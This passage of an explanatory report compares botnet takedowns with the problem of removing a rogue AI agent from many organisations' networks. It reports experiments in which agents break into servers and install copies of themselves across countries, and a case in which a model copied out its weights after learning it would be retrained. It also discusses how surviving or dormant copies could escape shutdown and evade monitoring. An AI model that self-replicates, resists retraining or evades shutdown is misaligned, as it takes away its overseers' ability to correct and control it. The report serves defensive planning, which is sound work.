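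Nadji and colleagues then examined 45 botnets active in April 2013. Of these, 25 had no reserve channel, 17 had a short list of reserve domain names, and three used a formula or contact between machines. They concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 by seizing domain names alone.

This forecast may be optimistic. The security company Damballa, where Antonakakis worked, was already tracking these botnets through their domain names, so the sample probably under-represents botnets that don't need domain names. Only a handful of actual takedowns count as clear operational successes, according to the description of *Revisiting Takedowns*, a USENIX discussion that Antonakakis led.

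### Measuring what a takedown missed

Nadji and colleagues also looked back at three takedowns by Microsoft. They used records from a large North American internet provider to compare how often machines looked up the domains Microsoft had seized with how often they looked up related domains it had not seized.

When Kelihos, a spam botnet, was taken down in September 2011, lookups of the seized domains stopped that day, and lookups of the other domains used by known malware stopped within days. But the malware could also get instructions from other infected machines, and new versions of Kelihos soon appeared. When a coalition of companies later shut down one of these versions, a strikingly similar botnet replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013).

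Microsoft missed much more in September 2012, when it took over the servers that looked up addresses under 3322.org to stop a botnet called Nitol. It redirected the addresses it considered malicious, but over the two weeks around the takedown, related domains with known links to malware received about 14 times as many lookups a day as the redirected ones. Any malicious 3322.org address that Microsoft overlooked also got a more reliable lookup service than before.

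These figures count lookups rather than infected machines, and some of the related domains may have belonged to other criminals, but neither limitation easily explains a ratio of 14. The ratio was slightly below 1 for Kelihos and for a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit.

Seizing every related domain would close more channels, but it would also take domains away from uninvolved people. In the Zeus case, only about 3% of the domains that had shared servers with the botnet looked malicious. CISA could tell SolarWinds victims to treat everything inside the trust boundary as compromised, because each victim owned what was inside. Defenders on the open internet have to be more selective, which makes them more likely to miss a channel.

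### TrickBot, 2020

TrickBot's operators used their botnet for several kinds of crime, including spreading ransomware. A federal court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to act against TrickBot on 12 October 2020, three weeks before the US elections, according to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020).

The operators already knew that somebody was targeting them. Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercriminals, had noticed an earlier operation against TrickBot on 22 September. US officials told the Washington Post that US Cyber Command was behind it. Together, the two operations had a strike window of at least 20 days.

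Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October the company had disabled 62 of the 69 core servers it had identified. The other seven were infected household or office devices, such as routers, that the operators used as servers. Internet providers had to clean those without cutting off the owners. The operators also tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one. In total, they disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

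Microsoft described cases in which it found a new server, worked out which legal steps it needed and got the server disabled in under three hours. Even this speed might not be enough under the earlier model of new footholds. The operators added about ten servers a day. If each lasted three hours, an average of about 1.2 would be running at any moment, and at least one would be running about 70% of the time. But in practice a new server is useful only once infected machines learn its address, which Microsoft points out also takes time.

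Microsoft aimed only to keep TrickBot busy until the election. It said this was working, because the operators seemed to be spending their time on new servers instead of new attacks and had turned to a rival group to spread their malware. Intel 471, an outside firm, partly agreed. It found that none of the control servers listed in one TrickBot sample could respond, but that a few others in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan still did, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*.

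The TrickBot botnet survived. Intel 471 thought significantly disrupting it would probably require cleaning the infected machines en masse while also acting against the servers and the people running them. Thirteen months later, TrickBot was still sending commands to infected machines.

### Emotet, 2021

Emotet's operators sold access to the machines they infected, and TrickBot's operators were among their customers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries acted together against Emotet. According to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), the operators had several hundred servers, some meant to help the botnet survive a takedown. Police took control of the system, shut it down from the inside and redirected infected machines to police-controlled servers.

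Police used Emotet's own update system to cut infected machines off from its operators. Police in one country replaced the malware on a server they controlled with a file they had made. Infected machines downloaded this file at their next update, and it replaced their list of servers and their encryption keys. After that, the machines reported to police servers instead of the operators' servers. Seizing the servers alone would have left the old list on every machine, and the operators might have regained control by breaking back into one of the web servers on that list.

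To deal with those web servers, the FBI told more than 20 US hosting companies about compromised addresses on their systems and alerted authorities in more than 50 countries to hundreds more, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. A participant in the takedown said the team had found and taken all the operators' backups, according to a journalist's post in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*.

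Security researcher Brad Duncan saw no Emotet activity for the next nine and a half months, apart from leftover emails in the first weeks (*Emotet Returns*, 2021). Cyber Daily's *Emotet* reported that on the evening of 14 November 2021, the German security company G DATA noticed TrickBot trying to install an unfamiliar program on infected machines. The program was a new version of Emotet. Researchers at Cisco Talos also saw TrickBot's servers sending infected machines commands to download it.

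G DATA's *Emotet is back* (2021) concluded that the police had apparently destroyed the old botnet for good, and that the new one was using TrickBot's infrastructure. The January operation seems to have removed every channel to Emotet's existing machines, which is about as much as a takedown can do. But somebody still had the code, and the incomplete 2020 operation against TrickBot had left it with machines to install the code on, which gave Emotet a way to return in 2021. Similarly, a second intruder survived the eviction at the Office of Personnel Management.

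### The KV botnet, 2023–24

The KV botnet consisted largely of old routers and firewalls in homes and small offices. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for China, used it to hide where its attacks on US infrastructure came from. In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the botnet's malware from hundreds of routers in the United States.

Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the large network company Lumen, could watch traffic between the operators' servers and the devices. Its report *KV-botnet* describes what the operators did after a judge signed the first warrant on 6 December. At 07:00 UTC on 8 December, they began an eight-hour session in which they targeted about 2,100 devices, and they worked for another ten hours the next day. This part of the botnet had previously averaged just over 100 compromised devices a month.

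The operators reacted within about two days, and perhaps sooner, because Black Lotus Labs had to infer from the warrant when the FBI started. But on 5 December, the day before the warrant, one of the operators' reserve servers first contacted an infected device, and they targeted about 171 firewalls. They may have expected a takedown or may only have been expanding. The session on 8 December was about 12 times as large, so the FBI's action probably explains most of the surge.

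Lumen blocked traffic to the botnet's known servers on 12 and 13 December and to reserve servers on 8 January. The researchers found no new control servers that month and concluded that the main part of the botnet was no longer effectively active.

This eviction worked, at least for a time, even though it took about a month and the operators noticed it and fought back. One reason may be that the malware existed only in the devices' memory, so every restart removed it and the operators had to break in again. Another may be that their reserve servers ran through a network whose owner was looking for them.

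JDY, the part of the botnet that scanned the internet for possible targets, did better. It doesn't appear to have been the FBI's main concern. Its operators let it go silent for about 15 days, probably while they tried to save the main part, and it shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650. SecurityWeek reported that the company SecurityScorecard saw it growing again in September 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 1,500 devices, according to Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*. Paganini (2026), in *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*, reports that it was scanning US military networks in particular.

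| Botnet | What defenders cut | How nearly at once | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, 2011 | Domain names, but not contact between infected machines | One day | New versions soon afterwards |
| TrickBot, 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers | At least 20 days, in two operations | Still controlling machines 13 months later |
| Emotet, 2021 | Servers, backups and the server lists on infected machines | Servers within a week, machines over a longer period | No new Emotet for nine and a half months |
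| KV, main part, 2023–24 | Malware on US routers, then servers | About a month | No new control servers in January 2024 |
| KV, JDY part, 2023–24 | Servers only | About a month | Back to its old size by June 2026 |

In these cases, completeness seems to have mattered more than speed. Defenders cut Kelihos's domains in a day but missed its reserve channel, while those acting more slowly against the main part of the KV botnet continued until nothing new appeared. Emotet's takedown was both fast and thorough, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The comparison is also rough, because the botnets were built differently and several of the results come from organisations that took part in the takedowns.

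### Cleaning the victims' machines

Cutting the command channel stops the operator from sending new orders, but it leaves the malware on the infected machines, and anything the operator installed earlier may keep working. The file police sent to machines infected with Emotet didn't remove ransomware or password-stealing programs that had arrived through the botnet. Other criminals controlled many of these programs, so owners still had to remove them to complete the eviction.

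Reaching the machines was slow as well. Police had identified about 45,000 apparently infected computers in the United States. Between 26 January and 19 February 2021, about 2,000 received the file. A computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it. The malware checked in about every 15 minutes, so most computers that could receive the file quickly probably did. The rest may have been off, already clean or unable to reach that server. The FBI, which had already obtained three warrants for the operation, said that thousands still hadn't received the file and asked the court for another 14 days.

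In late April, a program from Germany's federal police uninstalled Emotet from infected machines. The program could reach only machines that had picked up the police file, so Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) can't be quite right that Emotet was uninstalled from all infected devices.

Under a US federal rule of criminal procedure, a single judge can authorise remote access to damaged computers in five or more court districts, so the FBI doesn't need a separate warrant in each one. The Emotet warrant let agents collect the botnet's keys, server lists and addresses, but not the computer owners' files or messages.

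The FBI went further with the KV botnet, deleting the malware from the routers and changing them to block contact with the botnet's other devices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the FBI first tested the procedure extensively on the relevant router models, and the procedure didn't interfere with their normal functions. The FBI notified the owners afterwards, asking internet providers to pass on the message when it had no contact details.

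The protection was temporary. Restarting a router removed the changes that a court had allowed the FBI to make, leaving it open to the same attack as before. Most of these models were so old that their manufacturers no longer fixed security flaws, so the routers still needed replacing, and the FBI urged owners to do so.

The operation also didn't evict Volt Typhoon from the organisations the group had broken into, because the routers only concealed where the attacks came from. Each organisation still had to find and remove the group's footholds in its own network, and losing the routers gave the group reason to suspect that investigators were looking for those footholds too.

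The FBI has used court orders against other botnets. In January 2024 it disrupted a botnet of hundreds of routers that Russian military intelligence was using, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. Another operation disrupted a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices, whose operators tried and failed to stop the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. A central actor can therefore reach many private machines, at least when they run the same malware.

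### When losing contact triggers destruction

So far, we have assumed that an infected machine waits or looks for another server when it loses its operator. In November 2025, GitLab (2025) described malware that responds to this loss in a much more harmful way.

The malware was a new version of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that infects software packages on npm, a public registry from which programmers download them. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for passwords and keys and publishes them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. If it finds a key for publishing on npm, it adds itself to the programmer's own packages, which other people then download.

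GitLab found that the worm keeps checking whether it can use GitHub and npm. If it loses both, rather than just one, it tries to delete all the user's files and overwrite them so that nobody can recover them. If the worm can't use the victim's own GitHub key, it looks on GitHub for a key that it stole from somebody else.

This makes a simultaneous cut dangerous. GitLab warned that if GitHub deleted all the worm's pages while npm cancelled all the stolen keys, thousands of machines could destroy their owners' files at about the same time. The warning described what the code would do, and GitLab didn't report that this had happened.

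A single organisation faces the same problem. If it disconnects its network first, as CISA told SolarWinds victims to do, it cuts the worm off from both GitHub and npm. It should stop the worm before disconnecting anything, for example by switching off the infected machines and examining their disks from a clean computer. Keeping copies of important files where the worm can't reach them would greatly reduce the damage from a mistake.

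GitHub and npm can't switch off their users' computers, but they can choose what to cut off first. By GitLab's account, npm could remove the infected packages and cancel the stolen publishing keys while GitHub left the worm's access alone for a while. That would stop the worm from spreading through npm without meeting the condition for destruction. But the stolen passwords and keys would stay on public pages, where other criminals could collect them. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) puts their number at about 400,000. It also reports research by the security company Wiz that more than 60% of the stolen npm keys still worked in early December, though this may reflect slowness rather than caution.

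The Emotet operation suggests another approach. Police took control away from the operators but kept answering the infected machines, so the malware never lost contact with a server. GitHub might similarly let a stolen key pass the worm's check while removing the key's permission to read or change anything. Somebody would have to test this on an isolated machine first, since an error would set off the trigger.

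Delaying the cut makes sense only if owners clean machines faster than the worm spreads, so that fewer are at risk when the cut comes. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 machines are infected and, after a public warning, owners clean 20% of them a day. If the worm adds 5% to the number infected each day, about 1,600 machines are still infected after a week, and waiting has protected most of the owners. If it adds 25% a day, about 7,000 are infected, and waiting has made things worse.

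The case for delay also depends on what people stand to lose, and GitHub and npm would be deciding for people with very different stakes. A company with good backups may prefer a wiped laptop to another week with its keys on a public page, but someone whose laptop holds the only copy of years of work may not.

Defenders should also check that the trigger exists, since an intruder could gain time just by claiming to have one. GitLab could find the trigger by reading the worm's code, but an AI agent that decides for itself what to do when it loses contact may not have a trigger written in code.

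## Removing a rogue AI from many organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI could stop its agents on every network at once because it owned the computers that ran their models. In another case, a cloud company might own those computers, or the model might run on the victims' own machines, and then no single organisation could end the intrusion.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways neither its developers nor its users intended. AI agents that obey an attacker do not meet this definition, but removing them from many networks raises most of the same problems.

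### Who can stop the model

If the model runs on its developer's machines, the developer can end every run, block new ones and restrict access to the weights without anyone's permission. The victims still have to revoke stolen keys and remove other footholds, but they have more time because no agent is left to react. But the developer can miss a running copy, as OpenAI did in July, and a missed copy could use any foothold that earlier agents left within its reach.

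An agent may instead work through rented services. For example, the program that runs its loop might be on a rented server and send prompts to another company's model. If only the model provider closes the agent's account, the program may switch to another provider's model. If only the cloud company acts, the agent may restart on a server rented elsewhere. The companies therefore have to act together and look for accounts they haven't yet connected with the agent. With one surviving account, the agent could rent more machines for as long as it could pay. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the cost of a machine that can run a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour, or less than $50 a day.

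If the weights are on hardware the developer doesn't control, each copy can run by itself, and somebody has to find and switch off every machine that holds one. Even that isn't enough if the weights are public, because a small program and its instructions, if they survived, would be enough to download and install the model again. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from their own machine.

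| Where the model runs | What a simultaneous cut consists of | Who has to act | What one survivor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | Ending all runs and locking away the weights | The developer, then the victims | Use footholds that earlier agents left |
| Rented services | Closing all accounts and rented servers | Model providers and cloud companies | Rent more machines or change provider |
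| Hardware outside the developer's control | Isolating every machine that runs or stores a copy | Each owner, or police with a court order | Make more copies |

An agent could also move from one row of the table to another. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights, on the machines the agents broke into. Anthropic or OpenAI could have stopped the original agent, but not the Qwen model it had left behind with the same instructions.

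### The arithmetic of many networks

Without a central way to shut the AI down, each organisation has to remove it from its own network. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ.

| Chance of fully cleaning each network | All of 10 clean | All of 100 clean | All of 500 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
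| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If each organisation has a 99% chance of removing the AI, an average of one network in 100 stays compromised, or five in 500. A hundred organisations is a realistic number, judging by how many OpenAI has reportedly notified about its agents. The weakest organisations have the most effect on the chance of removing the AI everywhere. If 100 organisations each have a 99.9% chance of success and ten more each have only an 80% chance, the chance that all 110 are clean is about 10%.

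Failures are independent if one organisation's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely, but this is rarely the case. Suppose all 500 organisations follow the same instructions, which have a 1% chance of missing some kind of foothold and otherwise always work. Each network still has a 99% chance of being clean, and so do all 500 together, but there is a 1% chance that the eviction fails everywhere. Links between the networks are worse for the defenders, because recontamination and tip-offs can spread from one network to another, which lowers each network's chance of being clean below 99%.

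Repeating the clean-up can help more than improving the first round. If a second round has an independent 99% chance of removing whatever survived the first, each network's chance of being clean rises from 99% to 99.99%, and the chance that all 500 are clean rises from 0.7% to 95%. This works only if the survivors don't spread between rounds.

Whether a single survivor matters depends on what it is. A stolen key that no running agent knows about can wait for the next round, as can a copy of the weights on a machine that can't run them. A working copy with an internet connection and access to other suitable machines can undo the whole eviction. A copy that never spreads can also undo it if it is inside something like a power grid's control system.

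### Whether models can copy themselves

In 2024, METR described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat, which it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, leading models couldn't complete every step until recently.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores on 11 simplified tasks from a set that includes buying computing power and passing a financial service's identity checks. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a machine and keeping access to it, which matters most in an eviction. AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a model could copy itself in the real world.

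Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model there. Leaving out runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing Qwen 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. A fairly small Qwen model succeeded in copying its own weights in 33% of runs.

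The researchers also started that small model on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, or about 54 minutes per copy. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment. If each copy could make another every 54 minutes in practice, one surviving copy would become more than 1,000 in about nine hours.

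AI models almost certainly couldn't keep spreading from server to server today. Each server in the experiment had one easy weakness, no defences and hardware that could run the model, and the researchers supplied its address. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the internet is probably the main obstacle. Refusals could also break a chain, since a larger Qwen model refused in 62% of its first-stage runs, although anyone with the weights can train it not to refuse.

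Nobody tried to remove the copies either, so the experiment shows that a model can spread, but not that it can survive attempts to remove it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test closer to an eviction, in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down services while researchers observe whether the agent copies itself.

So far, models seem more able than inclined to copy themselves. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, but only after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The Palisade agents were following orders, but a criminal could give such orders too.

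A rogue AI may also be able to spread without copying its weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores whether a model can write out the code and training material for a successor, which would then do the same. A search for the original weights file would miss such a successor. The models rebuilt in each generation have at most about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), compared with 27 billion for the Qwen model that crossed three continents, so this is a concern for the future.

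### RAND's options of last resort

Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He examines an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and AI tools that would fight the rogue AI. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they are likely to be critical to an overall strategy.

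The pulse would come from nuclear weapons exploded high above the ground, intended to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then it might not work, because a windowless metal building cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may be similarly shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than the people fighting it, which is doubtful because those people need electricity too. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

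A global internet shutdown is the closest equivalent to CISA's first step, disconnecting the network. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Stop the main network operators from exchanging routes. The government would need control of nearly all the largest operators at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- Shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them American. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
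- Physically disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would remain.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Thousands of organisations would then have to clean their machines without being able to coordinate over the internet.

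The AI tools are the most speculative option. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a tool strong enough to win might need so much independence that people couldn't control it. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, though he has a low opinion of those.

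He suggests layering the measures, for example by using the hunting tools first and then shutting down the internet to keep the remaining copies apart. This reverses the order of an ordinary eviction. Defenders can't disconnect the network first because the tools have to travel over it, and the rogue AI could detect the tools before they arrive.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work, that governments should plan together beforehand, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. The limits he sets exclude the international cooperation he recommends, which makes the outlook bleaker than it needs to be. A copy of a large model also needs unusual hardware, so a coordinated shutdown of the data centres known to be running it would probably damage the AI more than cutting undersea cables would, with far less harm to everyone else.

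### Obstacles to a joint cut

A developer can stop its own model, and a cloud company can usually suspend a customer. Removing copies from other people's machines requires the owners' cooperation or a legal order. US courts have let the FBI remove botnet malware from private devices, but in those cases one program could clean every device. In the Palisade experiments, the copies used different file locations, start-up programs and settings, so a single removal program might miss some. A US warrant also gives the FBI no general authority over machines in Finland or India.

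Telling every organisation about the cut in advance also risks alerting the AI. If 100 organisations know the date and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping it from the AI, the chance that all of them succeed is again 37%. This favours acting through a handful of cloud companies where possible, so that fewer people know. But secrecy can also delay organisations in recognising that they face the same intruder. OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to discover that they were dealing with the same agents, and they might have connected their incidents sooner by sharing details. One compromise would be to share signs of the intrusion early, over systems the AI can't read, while telling only a few people when and how the cut will happen.

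Agreeing on a time beforehand would let organisations act together without exchanging messages during the cut. They would still need another way to report problems, since the cut might take down their email, cloud logs and any AI models they rent for the investigation. Few organisations have probably tested whether their responders can work with all of these down at once.

A wide shutdown would harm people long before anyone knew whether it had disrupted the AI. Vermeer lists industrial controls, finance, public safety and traffic management among the systems that depend on the internet. A narrower option is to target the hardware that can run the AI. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre processors that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, so most office computers couldn't run it. An organisation could isolate its few suitable machines first and keep the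 rest working while it looked for other footholds. This approach will become less useful as capable models shrink, and Air and colleagues say the smaller Qwen models already fit on high-end consumer hardware.

### Plans, exercises and channels

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that governments had no common way to analyse such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It recommends that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures and regularly practise escalating an alert, and that governments track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting. It cautions that these steps may not be enough, because ordinary security tools may not contain an AI and containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before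 anyone notices.

California, New York and the European Union now require AI incident reports, but The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that the United States has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 US experts in early 2025, and its findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. The survey took place more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so opinions may have changed. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

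Some AI companies have relaxed their rules on replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer counts it among the capabilities that trigger a higher level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has reclassified it so that it no longer holds up releases.

In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. A key need was to establish who was behind the attack, because the answer shapes how other countries should respond. A government that blames a rival for the AI's actions is unlikely to send that rival a list of compromised machines.

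The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. The White House called these "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and China's State Council called them AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, but the two sides were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss it at a summit on 18 and 19 November.

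The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. For an eviction, who is on the line matters more. A diplomat could assure the other side that an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack, which would be valuable. But to shut down copies in both countries at once, the line would have to reach people who can contact cloud companies and get machines switched off within the hour. The published descriptions cover warnings and don't mention joint removal. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they have to use the line.

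Other bodies could act without a new treaty. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and that the UN's technology office could develop protocols for cross-border incidents. Both steps would help governments coordinate, but neither body can shut down servers.

### Keeping the copies few

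If complete removal from hundreds of networks is so unlikely, defenders might aim instead to keep the number of copies small by removing them faster than they multiply. Suppose they remove each copy after an average of 14 days. If a copy makes another every 30 days on average, it makes about 0.47 new copies before its removal, and the population dies out. Each survivor of the original eviction then leads to an average of about two copies in total, including itself. If a copy instead makes another every 7 days on average, it makes an average of two before its removal. A single survivor then has a 50% chance of starting a population that keeps growing, and the chance that at least one of five survivors does so is 97%.

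Defenders can also slow how fast the AI copies itself by fixing security weaknesses, checking who rents powerful computers and watching for large data transfers. A copy that lacks money or hardware may be too slow to do much harm. Organisations already handle most criminals in a similar way, limiting the harm they do without eliminating them.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for resilience, on the grounds that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, points out that defences that stop an AI from doing harm would also work against an AI that obeys a malicious owner, whereas removing a rogue AI would not. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents where regaining control would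 be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the latter, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI could attack.

However, the sums depend on rates that can change. Copies might become better at finding machines, or move to a smaller model that runs on many more of them. If the time between copies fell from 30 days to 10, a population that had been dying out would start to grow, and the defenders might not notice until they had far more copies to remove. A copy can also stay switched off for months, when it uses no computing power and gives monitoring tools very little to detect. TrickBot survived a takedown with a few of its servers and later helped Emotet return.

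For models like the ones Air and colleagues tested, keeping the number of copies small looks achievable and much less disruptive than shutting down large parts of the internet. The copies need scarce hardware and easy targets, and a single copy could do only limited damage in most places. The case for complete removal is much stronger for an AI that could cause a catastrophe from one machine. Such an AI would probably also be the hardest to remove, and defenders might not know which kind they were facing until it acted.
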